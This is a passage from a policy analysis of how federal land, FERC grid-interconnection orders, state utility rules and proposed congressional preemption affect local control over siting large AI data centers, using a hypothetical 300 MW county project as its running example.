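A company can also try to acquire federal land outright. Highland Digital wants to build at least four data centers on 36 acres of Prince William Forest Park in Virginia and has offered the National Park Service 73 acres of wetlands in exchange, according to the Center for Western Priorities' *Data center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026). A swap would make the 36 acres private and subject to county zoning, so Highland Digital would still need the county's approval to use them.

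### Energy Department and military sites

The Energy Department published a list of 16 possible sites in April 2025 and chose four that summer. One is at Idaho National Laboratory, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Federal land is being used to ‘power the global AI race’* (2025). The others are at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River in South Carolina. The largest proposal with a stated size is a $100 billion, 1.8 GW campus at Paducah. The AI Now Institute's *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* opposes all leases of federal land for data centers, arguing that the AI boom has brought no clear public benefit and that nobody has shown that data centers can reliably get the resources they need.

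The armed forces have more land near cities, where a data center may meet more opposition. The Navy wants to redevelop a 70-acre campus in San Diego's Midway District, called NAVWAR after the command based there. The development team it chose has acknowledged considering a data center (Bowen, 2026, *San Diego lawmakers oppose data center concept at NAVWAR campus*). Public records show that developer Doug Manchester's firm talked to energy utilities about a 400 MW facility on the site, where earlier plans had included housing (Elmer, 2026, *Manchester Group Pitches Massive Data Center at NAVWAR Site*).

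San Diego's city council took up a temporary ban on large data centers in October. The ban would do almost nothing to stop the Navy project, according to Voice of San Diego's *Trump Wants Data Centers on Military Land* (2026). But Congress controls how the Navy uses its land, and two proposals from lawmakers would change the plan. A bill from Representative Sara Jacobs would require local approval for any data center on the property (Elmer, *Congress Could Give San Diego More Say Over Proposed Data Center*, 2026). If it passed, the city would have a veto over this site that its zoning probably cannot provide. A congressman has also proposed that the project include military housing (Nieberg, *As Navy takes heat over San Diego data center pitch*, 2026).

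### Which state and local laws still apply

When a federal agency builds for itself on its own land, states and cities cannot regulate it without Congress's consent. But state law generally applies to a private company leasing the land, unless it conflicts with federal law.

The leading case is *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock*, a 1987 Supreme Court decision. A company was mining limestone in a national forest at Big Sur under a plan the Forest Service had approved. California's coastal commission told the company it also needed a state permit. The company sued, arguing that federal law left the state no power to require one, and lost five to four.

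The majority distinguished between land-use planning, which chooses what the land is for, and environmental regulation, which limits the damage from that use. The justices assumed, without deciding, that California could not apply its land-use plans to the mine. But the commission said it wanted only to set environmental conditions. Because the company had sued before seeing any, it had to show that every possible condition would be unlawful. The Court left open whether a condition could be so severe that it made mining impractical and amounted to a ban.

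Lower courts have stopped local governments from using county zoning, a form of land-use planning, to block federally approved projects. In 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that Ventura County, California, could not require an oil company with a federal lease in a national forest to get a county permit. In 1998 another appeals court struck down a South Dakota county's ban on new surface metal mines in an area that was mostly federal land.

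Those rulings suggest that a county could not use zoning to block a data center with a valid federal lease or right-of-way, but they do not settle the matter because they concerned oil and minerals. Congress had passed laws to develop those resources on federal land, and it has not done the same for data centers. A county could also argue that the 1976 act does not allow rights-of-way for data centers. If so, the right-of-way would be invalid, and there would be no federal permission for the county's zoning to conflict with.

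States have more power than counties over BLM rights-of-way. The 1976 act says each grant must require the company to meet state environmental and siting standards where they are stricter than federal ones. In 1981 an appeals court ruled that a federal power agency had to meet Washington State's siting standards for a transmission line but did not need the state's certificate. Nevada might therefore be able to apply statewide noise limits or setbacks to data centers on BLM land. A statewide ban would be harder to defend on that land, because the state would in effect be deciding how federal land may be used.

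The rules differ on federal enclaves, which include many military bases. A state has given up most of its power to legislate in an enclave, and laws it passed afterward usually do not apply there unless Congress allows them. Federal pollution laws do apply.

### What a federal site still needs

If the 300 MW project moved to BLM land, it would probably no longer need the rezoning or the special use permit. But BLM would have to review it under NEPA, which the developer avoids by building on private farmland.

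The utility would still have to connect the campus. Federal ownership of the land does not move a data center up the queue for a connection, and a remote site may need longer power lines. The Boulder City developer plans to buy electricity from outside Nevada to avoid waiting for the state's main utility. Rhea Data proposes its own gas plant, which would need a fuel supply and an air permit. On most federal land, a state agency issues that permit, as it would on private land.

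A developer that builds on federal land to avoid a city's control may still need the city's water. The Boulder City data center would get water for dust control from the city's wastewater plant, though the developer says it would buy from commercial sources within 50 miles if the city did not supply it. The Southern Nevada Water Authority's ban on evaporative cooling also influenced the design. The servers would have a closed, air-cooled system that needs up to 400,000 gallons of fluid for the initial fill and little afterward.

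A new entrance onto a state highway usually needs a state permit, and heavy construction traffic may need the county's permission to use its roads. A county that refused every road permit just to block a data center would invite the same legal challenge as one that used zoning to block it. States can also withhold tax breaks. Nevada's governor has said that the tax break for Townsite's solar farm cannot transfer to the data center. Such decisions could affect a lot of land. Representative Dina Titus, whose district includes Boulder City, wrote in a letter to the governor that about 88 percent of Nevada is public land.

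### How much capacity federal land could hold

Only a few proposals have a published power figure. For the rest of BLM's applications, acreage gives a rough idea of power. The 300 MW project has 0.75 MW per acre, and the Boulder City project would have about 1.9.

| Site | Status | Possible capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Boulder City, Nevada | Approved, then stayed | 0.17 GW |
| Navy campus, San Diego | Under consideration | 0.4 GW |
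| Paducah, Kentucky | Proposed | 1.8 GW |
| BLM proposals, 17,600 acres | Mostly early applications | 13 to 33 GW, estimated from acreage |

The Energy Department study that forecast data centers' share of US electricity implies that they will need about 34 to 92 GW of new capacity between 2023 and 2028, if they run at half of capacity on average. The first three sites total about 2.4 GW, or 3 to 7 percent of that growth. The BLM proposals could in theory cover a much larger share, but that estimate is weak because some of the acreage would go to power plants and empty buffers, and companies may never build on much of it. The table also omits Energy Department and military sites without a published size.

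A few gigawatts of data centers on federal land by 2030 seems plausible, but tens of gigawatts seem unlikely. There is enough land for much more. At 0.75 MW per acre, even 92 GW would fit on about 123,000 acres, or 0.05 percent of what BLM manages. But most BLM land is in 12 western states, far from the data center cluster in Northern Virginia. Developers that want to be near that cluster will usually have to buy private land and seek county approval.

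## Federal action on connecting data centers to the grid

A data center usually needs power from the public grid, wherever it is built. The federal orders on permits do not change the 300 MW project's five-year wait for a connection. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC, the federal regulator of interstate transmission, to address such waits. FERC has since pressed regional grid operators to study large customers' connection requests faster and to let some of them start taking power before utilities finish every upgrade. It has left retail electricity and data center siting to the states, and in October 2026 it rejected most of one operator's plan, partly because the plan intruded on state authority.

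### From application to power

A large load is a single customer big enough to need its own grid study. The threshold is often 20 MW, though FERC now suggests 50 MW. The developer of the 300 MW campus applies to the local utility, shows that it controls the land, estimates how much power it will need each year, and pays for the study. In the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, an applicant pays a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit. Those sums are small compared with the cost of a $2 billion campus, so a developer can afford to request power in several places and build in only one.

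Engineers then model the grid with the campus running. They check whether the failure of one line would overload others, and whether voltage would hold steady if 300 MW of servers shut off at once. These studies take about nine months in some regions. SPP also prohibits large loads from changing their demand by more than 20 MW a minute, so this campus would need at least 15 minutes to go from idle to full power.

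The study produces a list of upgrades. The new substation mainly serves the campus, and the developer usually pays for it. Stronger lines elsewhere are called "network upgrades" and also serve other customers. Utilities often recover their cost through transmission rates that everyone pays. Construction takes most of the five years. The utility then energizes the campus, perhaps one 50 MW building at a time.

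The developer may never deal directly with the regional grid operator. PJM Interconnection, the largest operator, covers Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. It provides transmission service to the utility, which sells electricity to the data center. FERC regulates the transmission service, and the state regulates the retail sale.

### What FERC controls and what states control

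The Federal Power Act of 1935 draws that line. The main decisions about a data center's power fall on either side of it:

| Decision | Who usually has authority |
|---|---|
| How operators study transmission service and choose upgrades | FERC |
| Transmission rates and wholesale power sales | FERC |
| The price and terms of the data center's electricity | State commission, or the board of a municipal utility or cooperative |
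| Which companies may sell it electricity | State |
| Where to build the data center or a power plant | State and local governments |

City-owned utilities and many customer-owned cooperatives are exempt from much of FERC's authority. FERC did not require five such transmission owners in PJM, including the cities of Cleveland and Hamilton, Ohio, to respond to its June 2026 order. PJM's response still had to cover the parts of its rules that concern them.

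### The Energy Department's request

FERC regulates how power plants connect to the interstate grid. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who can by law propose rules to FERC, proposed on October 23, 2025, that it also regulate how the largest customers connect. The proposal covered loads of 20 MW or more that connect directly to interstate transmission, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. It would have standardized deposits, required that new loads be studied together with new power plants, and charged each data center for all the network upgrades it caused.

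The department argued that connecting a customer to a transmission line is part of transmission service, which FERC regulates. It said states would keep their authority over retail sales and power plant siting, but acknowledged that FERC had avoided regulating such connections. State regulators objected to the expansion of federal power. A data center is normally a retail customer, and states decide how utilities serve retail customers. If FERC controlled the connection, a state commission could still set the price of the electricity but might no longer decide when and on what terms the utility had to connect the customer.

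Both positions have some support in the statute. The department's position was riskier in court, because FERC would have had to defend a new national power after decades of leaving the matter mostly to states.

### Co-location in PJM

FERC acted first on the narrower problem of co-location, which means siting a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly. The data center may then draw little from the grid but still depend on it if the plant fails. PJM's rules did not explain clearly what service such a data center needed or what it should pay. FERC addressed those gaps in its *Order On Show Cause Proceeding* (2025), issued on December 18, and found PJM's tariff, its federally approved rulebook, unjust and unreasonable.

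Some companies and others argued that states should regulate these arrangements. According to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*, FERC disagreed because it has exclusive authority over how power plants connect to the interstate grid.

The order created three new transmission services. If the 300 MW campus moved next to a new 250 MW gas plant, PJM would plan to deliver the full 300 MW under ordinary service. Under "firm contract demand" service, the campus could reserve 50 MW and promise never to draw more. If the gas plant failed, the campus would have to shut down servers or start its diesel generators. Under a non-firm version, the campus would draw power only when the grid had room. The third is temporary. It lets a campus that wants full service take interruptible power while the utility builds the upgrades. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New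 Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* predicts that this will bring data centers online sooner.

FERC also rejected PJM's existing rules on "netting," which let some customers subtract on-site generation from their demand before paying for transmission. With netting, the campus in this example might pay for only 50 MW while the grid had to be able to supply all 300. In June, FERC upheld that finding, set some terms for the new services and sent other parts back to PJM (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*, 2026). According to Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues' *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation* (2026), none of the services was "fully finalized" at that point.

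### Six orders instead of a rule

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional operators it regulates to justify or revise their rules for large loads. The operators had to address studies, upgrade costs, co-location, service for customers willing to cut their demand, and power plants built near large loads.

FERC's order for PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), suggests that studies of large loads be finished in 60 to 90 days. The orders would also make applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere, which should help utilities spot projects in several queues at once. But the orders do not themselves change any tariff, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out.

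FERC said the six regions differ too much for one rule to be the most efficient solution. SPP, for example, already had a fast study process for large loads, while PJM had not proposed one. Chairman Laura Swett also said separate orders were more legally durable. Analysts told Bloomberg Law that the approach protected FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026).

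FERC's legal reasoning is much narrower than the department's. FERC reasons that it can regulate transmission studies because they determine which network upgrades a utility must build, and the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates. FERC does not need to claim authority over the data center as a customer. Under the order, states will continue to regulate "any siting decisions and construction associated with the large load project," so the order does not apply to a county's zoning vote.

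*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, although the Department of Energy (2026) applauded the result. The orders do not cover utilities that do not belong to a regional grid operator, including most in the Southeast. FERC kept the rulemaking open and could still use it to cover them.

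The states' objection remains. Commissioner Judy Chang hoped the narrower approach would ease their concerns but invited them to say so if it did not. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would use more of its transmission authority "if our hand is forced" and warned operators that it would dictate solutions if they failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). White & Case sees another weakness because FERC relied mostly on comments about a national rule to criticize six particular tariffs, and a court might want evidence specific to each region.

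### The operators' answers and FERC's rejections

The operators' answers were due in mid-August, but FERC allowed them to request up to 90 more days if they were preparing specific reforms. Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five operators have since submitted proposals. They filed on November 16, about when a full extension would have ended.

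PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The review would take at least four times as long as FERC suggested for studying a load. It could still save time if it showed that a new plant near a data center made some upgrades unnecessary. Other operators focused on flexible demand, cost transparency and rules for customers that bring their own power supply.

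FERC had already dealt with two other PJM plans. One was a "backstop" auction to buy commitments from power plants, because PJM expected too little generation to meet its growing demand. PJM had planned to take offers from September 30, but postponed the auction after FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of questions about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

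PJM's original procurement target was 6,800 MW. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that by November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 MW. That would be a 91 percent drop, which suggests that many of the data centers in earlier forecasts were far from certain.

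The other plan would have let new data centers connect without bringing their own power supply, provided PJM could cut them off first in a shortage. On October 9 FERC rejected most of it. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026) says the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. The commissioners wrote that federal law leaves "any retail sale" to the states, as quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) notes that two small pieces of the plan survived.

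PJM also has no general power to refuse data centers. Its independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that power, but FERC denied the complaint, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. PJM can find that a campus needs years of upgrades, but it cannot refuse the campus simply because the region has too few power plants.

### Texas as a contrast

Texas has fewer of these jurisdictional problems. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid entirely within the state, and FERC does not regulate wholesale sales there. The legislature could therefore settle in one statute the issues that FERC and the PJM states are still dividing between them.

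Texas Senate Bill 6 of 2025 covers new loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. Large loads that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power in a grid emergency. State regulators also review plans to put a large new load beside an existing power plant, because the plant might supply less electricity to other customers.

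The law has not ended the wait to connect, and ERCOT's studies have run into delays. When an operator studies requests one at a time, each new project can make an earlier project's results outdated. ERCOT has been moving toward studying projects in groups. This should reduce repeat work, but a developer who is ready early may have to wait for the rest of the group.

A delay in the grid connection study matters more in Texas because counties there have almost no zoning power. If the 300 MW campus were built on Texas farmland outside any city, it would normally need no rezoning, and the grid connection might be the only approval that could delay it for years.

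### Who pays for the upgrades

Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in Dominion's part of PJM, largely from data centers, led to roughly $12 billion in transmission investment across the region. Spending on that scale explains why an Ohio cooperative is concerned about data centers in Virginia. At $1.2 billion per GW, a 300 MW campus would account for $360 million, though actual costs vary a lot by site.

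Existing customers may have to pay for upgrades that mainly benefit a data center, or for the whole upgrade if the data center never opens. FERC's June orders address the second risk with "cost recovery agreements." The customer that buys transmission service for a data center, often its utility, would guarantee a minimum payment and post security. The utility could meet the security requirement with security that the developer had already posted under a retail contract.

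This is less than the 100 percent charge the Energy Department proposed. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order did not address how to allocate the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

FERC can limit how much of the cost moves from one utility to another, but state commissions decide how a utility divides its share among homes, shops and data centers. PJM likewise said its backstop auction would succeed only if states protected retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

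Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts data centers above 20 MW in a separate customer class so that regulators can charge them for the costs they cause. Virginia regulators approved a new class for Dominion customers of 25 MW or more, starting in 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generation. A 300 MW campus that filled only half its buildings would still pay for 255 MW of transmission and distribution capacity and 180 MW of generation, which would make developers without tenants hesitate to sign.

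The federal government has relied on voluntary promises from large technology companies. Under the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, the companies agreed to supply or pay for the new generation they need and to cover the cost of grid upgrades. A household cannot use the pledge to dispute a bill. The promises become enforceable only when a utility puts them in a contract or regulators put them in a tariff. In September 2026, the House passed a bill on who pays these costs, but House passage alone does not change rates.

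### What faster connection does to local leverage

Shortening the study for the 300 MW project from nine months to 90 days would save the developer only about six months out of five years. The utility would still have to order transformers and build the substation and lines.

Interruptible service could save far more time. In June 2026, FERC approved a form of it in SPP that lets large loads take power for up to seven years while they wait for firm service. Suppose the campus were in SPP, its substation took two years, and upgrades elsewhere on the grid took another three. It might open after two years if it agreed to cut its demand whenever the grid lacked capacity.

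That would leave the county board's power to refuse unchanged but make its timing more important, because a 12-month zoning review would take up half the wait for power. If the utility will not order equipment until the county approves the land, delaying the zoning vote by a year delays the opening by a year.

State commissions would lose a little influence over data centers but keep much of it. If FERC sets firm study deadlines, a state will find it harder to slow data centers by letting transmission studies drag on. But commissions still approve retail rates and many special contracts. State agencies also choose the routes of most new transmission lines, although Congress has given FERC limited backup power over some of them. FERC's October decision left the states to decide when a utility may cut off a data center during a shortage, so a commission could require data centers to accept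 these cutoffs as a condition of service.

Municipal utilities and cooperatives also keep much of their bargaining power. A city council that controls a utility can ask a data center to pay a larger deposit, sign a longer contract or supply its own power, though the utility's duty to serve may prevent an outright refusal. In most states, each utility has an exclusive territory, so a developer that dislikes the terms usually has to find another site.

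A developer can avoid the utility by generating all its own power. State law determines whether it can instead buy power from another company on the site, since some states treat such a seller as a utility. West Virginia has passed a law to encourage microgrids (small local power networks) for data centers. A campus with no grid connection would also avoid PJM's transmission studies, but it would need spare turbines or batteries in case a generator failed, and probably a gas pipeline.

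It would also need an air permit that is much harder to get. The original project keeps its diesel generators out of the major-source program by capping their running hours, but a cap would not work for the campus's main power supply. If gas turbines emitted 0.2 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, supplying the campus for a year would produce about 260 tons, above both major-source thresholds. Better pollution controls could lower that figure but would cost more.

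In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI ran gas turbines at its data center before it had an air permit. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary and exempt, which environmental groups disputed. The permit decision was made locally by the county health department, which issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. Opponents appealed.

Where state law lets counties regulate power plants, the supervisors in the 300 MW example could also approve the server buildings but refuse the turbines, which would send the developer back to the utility's queue.

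## Attempts in Washington to override state and local law

No federal agency currently has the power to approve a private data center in place of a county, but Congress could grant it. The House came closest to overriding local control in May 2025, when it passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. Critics argue it would have applied to zoning. The Senate removed the moratorium, and the Trump administration has since exempted data center siting from its own plans to override state AI laws.

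### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium was one section of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill that the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. It would have barred states and their "political subdivisions," which include counties and cities, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision software for ten years. Shortly before the vote, the House limited the text to models and systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

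The Senate's first version made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. States could still have passed AI laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* predicts that few would have done so if they could not enforce them. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

### Whether it would have reached zoning

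The moratorium did not mention data centers, but *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, from the liberal advocacy group Center for American Progress Action, argues that it would have covered them. It cites the bill's definition of an AI system as "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates even partly using AI, since data centers are full of hardware. It also cites the bill's exemption for laws that "streamline licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement, or reporting procedures" to help people adopt AI. The group reasons that Congress would have had little reason to protect zoning laws that help AI unless the moratorium also covered zoning laws that hinder it.

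The National Conference of State Legislatures had the same worry, and on May 13, 2025, it warned a House committee that the moratorium would circumvent states' authority over "the permitting, construction and operation of data centers within their borders."

The narrower reading is that the moratorium covered AI products but not buildings. A server runs AI software, but it is not obviously hardware that operates *using* AI, and the building that houses it fits the definition even less. The word "zoning" could refer to rules on where companies may operate delivery robots or drones. Courts usually look for clear language before concluding that Congress has displaced a traditional local power such as land use. The bill also exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable systems.

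If the moratorium had taken effect before the vote on the 300 MW project, the county's agricultural zoning would probably have survived on either reading, because it excludes factories and warehouses as well as data centers. A noise limit only for data centers would have been less certain to survive. It would apply whether the servers ran AI or stored bank records, but a developer could argue that nearly all large new data centers are for AI. A ban on "AI data centers" would have been the easiest to attack.

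Center for American Progress Action therefore goes too far when it concludes that the moratorium would have made local control impossible. It published its report during the 2026 midterm campaign and aimed it at Republicans who had voted for the bill and were now promising to protect local control. But the moratorium was worded loosely enough to lead to lawsuits, and the group points out that private companies could have sued. A rural county might have dropped a data center ordinance to avoid years in court, even if it had a good chance of winning.

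### The December 2025 order and the National Policy Framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband money, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations*.

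The order also instructed presidential advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state government's own use of AI. The advisers may still propose permitting reforms that affect data centers if the reforms apply generally. They could, for example, recommend a federal deadline for all local construction permits, including those for warehouses and apartment blocks.

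The exemption applies only to the recommendation, not to the threat to withhold money, although the Center for American Progress called an exemption from the threat an "easy inclusion," according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. If the Commerce Department treated a statewide data center ban as an AI law, the state could in theory lose broadband funds. A county zoning code is a less likely target because the order concerns state laws.

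The task force would also have few legal grounds for challenging zoning. It would need to show that an ordinance conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and no federal statute gives companies a right to build data centers. The administration could argue that the ordinance burdens interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the affected farms were in other states. A county that refuses both local and out-of-state developers should have at least as strong a defense.

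In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," but to leave in place state zoning laws and states' authority "to determine the placement of AI infrastructure."

That wording protects zoning more plainly than the order did. "Placement" covers a refusal to rezone farmland but may not cover a noise limit or a rule about electricity use. The White House also wants to stop states from regulating AI development, so a state cap on the computing power companies could use to train AI models would probably fall outside the exemption, even if the state allowed data centers. The framework, which Congress has no obligation to follow, would preserve the authority of states, so it would not stop a state from taking zoning power away from its counties.

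### Bills since the moratorium

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas has tried to free data centers from energy regulation without changing zoning. His Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives (DATA) Act of 2026 would create a category of "consumer-regulated" utilities that have no physical connection to the public grid. It would exempt these utilities from the Federal Power Act and from regulation by FERC and the Energy Department, according to Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands*. JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* cautions that operating without a grid connection may not be realistic for every data center.

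The exemption may also change less than it appears to. An isolated plant that serves one campus may involve no interstate transmission or wholesale sales, so FERC might already have no authority over it. If the 300 MW developer used such a plant, the county would still vote on the land, and the developer would still need an air permit for the turbines because the bill does not lift the Clean Air Act.

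Representative Michael Baumgartner's Protect American AI Act would protect permits from lawsuits over environmental reviews, but a developer would still have to get the permits first. Its wording sounds like zoning, defining a covered application as one to "site, construct, expand, or operate" a data center or related infrastructure, as set out in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protect American AI Act*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026) reported that the committee put off a vote in March 2026. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican on the committee, said he would vote no "because no industry deserves special treatment under the law," according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

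By August, Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan, a Republican who had voted for the 2025 bill, wanted to protect local zoning. He introduced the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), which would not let federal agencies "override, bypass, or displace" state or local siting authority on non-federal land, or make a local government give up that authority in return for federal money for a data center.

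Barrett's bill would mostly confirm current law, since agencies have no such power today. It would not help Boulder City, Nevada, where the disputed data center is on federal land. A later Congress could also repeal it. Its funding rule covers only federal funds "for such data centers," so an agency that already had authority to attach conditions to highway or broadband grants could still try to do so. FastDemocracy's *HR 10119* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on August 20.

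Congress has moved faster on energy and federal permits. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the Senate 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026, two weeks after the midterm elections. The House passed it on December 1 and sent it to President Trump, according to the White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it a major boost for the AI boom.

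The bill would make it harder for the government to withdraw a permit it has granted. Projects would keep their permits except in extraordinary circumstances, after a violation of law or under a court order, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). Opponents fear this would lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land, Lavelle (2026) reports in *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight*. The exception for violations of law should leave some room for challenges like the one in Boulder City.

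The bill also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, which goes further than FERC did in June. Senator Martin Heinrich's office estimates that data centers would pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the bill helps data centers but also has drawbacks for them. Supporters and critics have argued mainly about electricity bills, pollution and federal permits. A firmer wetland permit would change little for the 300 MW project, but higher transmission charges could matter a great deal.

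### What Congress could lawfully do

Congress could override county zoning. The Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce, and data centers sell computing across state lines. This power can extend to private land. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules for strip mines on private land over Virginia's objection that they invaded its power over land use.

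The rule against commandeering bars Congress from ordering state and local governments to carry out federal policy. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make states choose between regulating radioactive waste as it instructed and taking ownership of the waste. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers.

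A law that ordered the five supervisors to rezone the farm would break that rule. Congress could instead give the developer a right to build and declare conflicting zoning void. The supervisors would not have to do anything, and a court would stop the county if it tried to enforce its zoning. Under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a preemption law must rest on one of Congress's powers and regulate private parties. Judges look at what a law does, so Congress can write "no state shall enforce" if the effect is to give companies a right. The 2025 moratorium would probably have passed that test where it blocked laws on AI companies.

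Even if Congress overrode the zoning vote, the 300 MW project would still depend on the county authority's water, and county inspectors would normally check its buildings. Congress could let the developer use federal or private inspectors instead, but it would have more trouble ordering the county to enlarge its water plant. The developer might therefore have to drill wells under state law or choose a cooling system that uses less water.

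Congress can also pay for cooperation. In 1987, the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of a state's highway money if the state allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In 2012, the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money, which amounted to more than a tenth of the average state's budget. A modest grant for states that restrict local bans on data centers would probably be lawful, but some states would turn it down.

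### Cell towers

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local governments keep their zoning power over cell towers but limited how they could use it. A city may not favor one phone company over a competitor without good reason, or adopt rules that have the effect of prohibiting service. It must decide within a reasonable time, and it must give any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. A city cannot reject a tower over residents' fears about radio emissions if the tower meets federal limits on those emissions. A company that loses has 30 days to sue.

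In 2009 the Federal Communications Commission defined "reasonable time" as 150 days for a new tower and 90 days for equipment added to an existing one. The Supreme Court later rejected a challenge to the commission's authority to interpret the deadline.

If Congress applied similar rules to data centers, the county would have about five months to decide on the 300 MW project instead of twelve. The supervisors could still vote no, but they would have to cite evidence, such as a noise study or traffic counts. That would be a large change for a rezoning, which they can now refuse on broad policy grounds.

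The rule against prohibiting service would not work as well for data centers. A phone company needs towers near its customers, so a city that refuses every tower can leave them without a signal. A data center can serve people hundreds of miles away, so one county's refusal would rarely stop anyone from using AI. Congress would have to write a different test, perhaps one that forbade countywide bans.

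### Gas pipelines

Congress went much further with interstate gas pipelines. Under the Natural Gas Act of 1938, a company asks FERC to certify that the public needs its pipeline. FERC studies the route and its environmental effects, takes comments from towns and landowners, and can attach conditions. The certificate overrides county zoning, and since a 1947 amendment it has also let the company take land by eminent domain. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that this includes land owned by a state.

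States have still stopped pipelines, because Congress left them powers under other laws. FERC approved the Constitution Pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York in 2014, but New York denied the project a certificate under the Clean Water Act in 2016. The developer abandoned the pipeline in 2020 but later tried to revive it.

A federal license of this kind could remove the county's vote on the 300 MW project, but it would also create a federal decision where there is now almost none. Unless Congress provided an exemption, the agency would have to review the whole campus under NEPA, and opponents could sue over that review. A developer whose county was willing to rezone might well prefer the local process.

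### Transmission lines

The record on transmission lines is much weaker. In 2005 Congress gave FERC "backstop" authority to issue a permit for a new line if a state had "withheld approval" for more than a year, but only within a corridor that the Energy Department had designated as needing more transmission.

Opponents challenged both steps in court and won. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that a state that denied a permit had not "withheld approval," so FERC could act when a state delayed but not when it refused. In 2011 another appeals court threw out the corridors because the Energy Department had not properly consulted the states or studied the environmental effects.

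Congress gave FERC authority over outright refusals in 2021. By the end of 2025, two decades after the original law, FERC had not issued a permit under it. Representative Scott Peters tried to simplify the process again with the *Streamlining Powerlines Essential to Electric Demand and Reliability Act of 2025*. The permitting bill that Congress passed in December 2026 should make transmission lines easier to build, so FERC's permitting record may improve.

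A federal backstop for data centers might have the same problems. If it let the 300 MW developer turn to a federal agency only after a refusal or a year's delay, the two-year option on the land could expire during the federal review. The threat of a federal decision might still push some counties to negotiate.

### Whether Congress will override zoning

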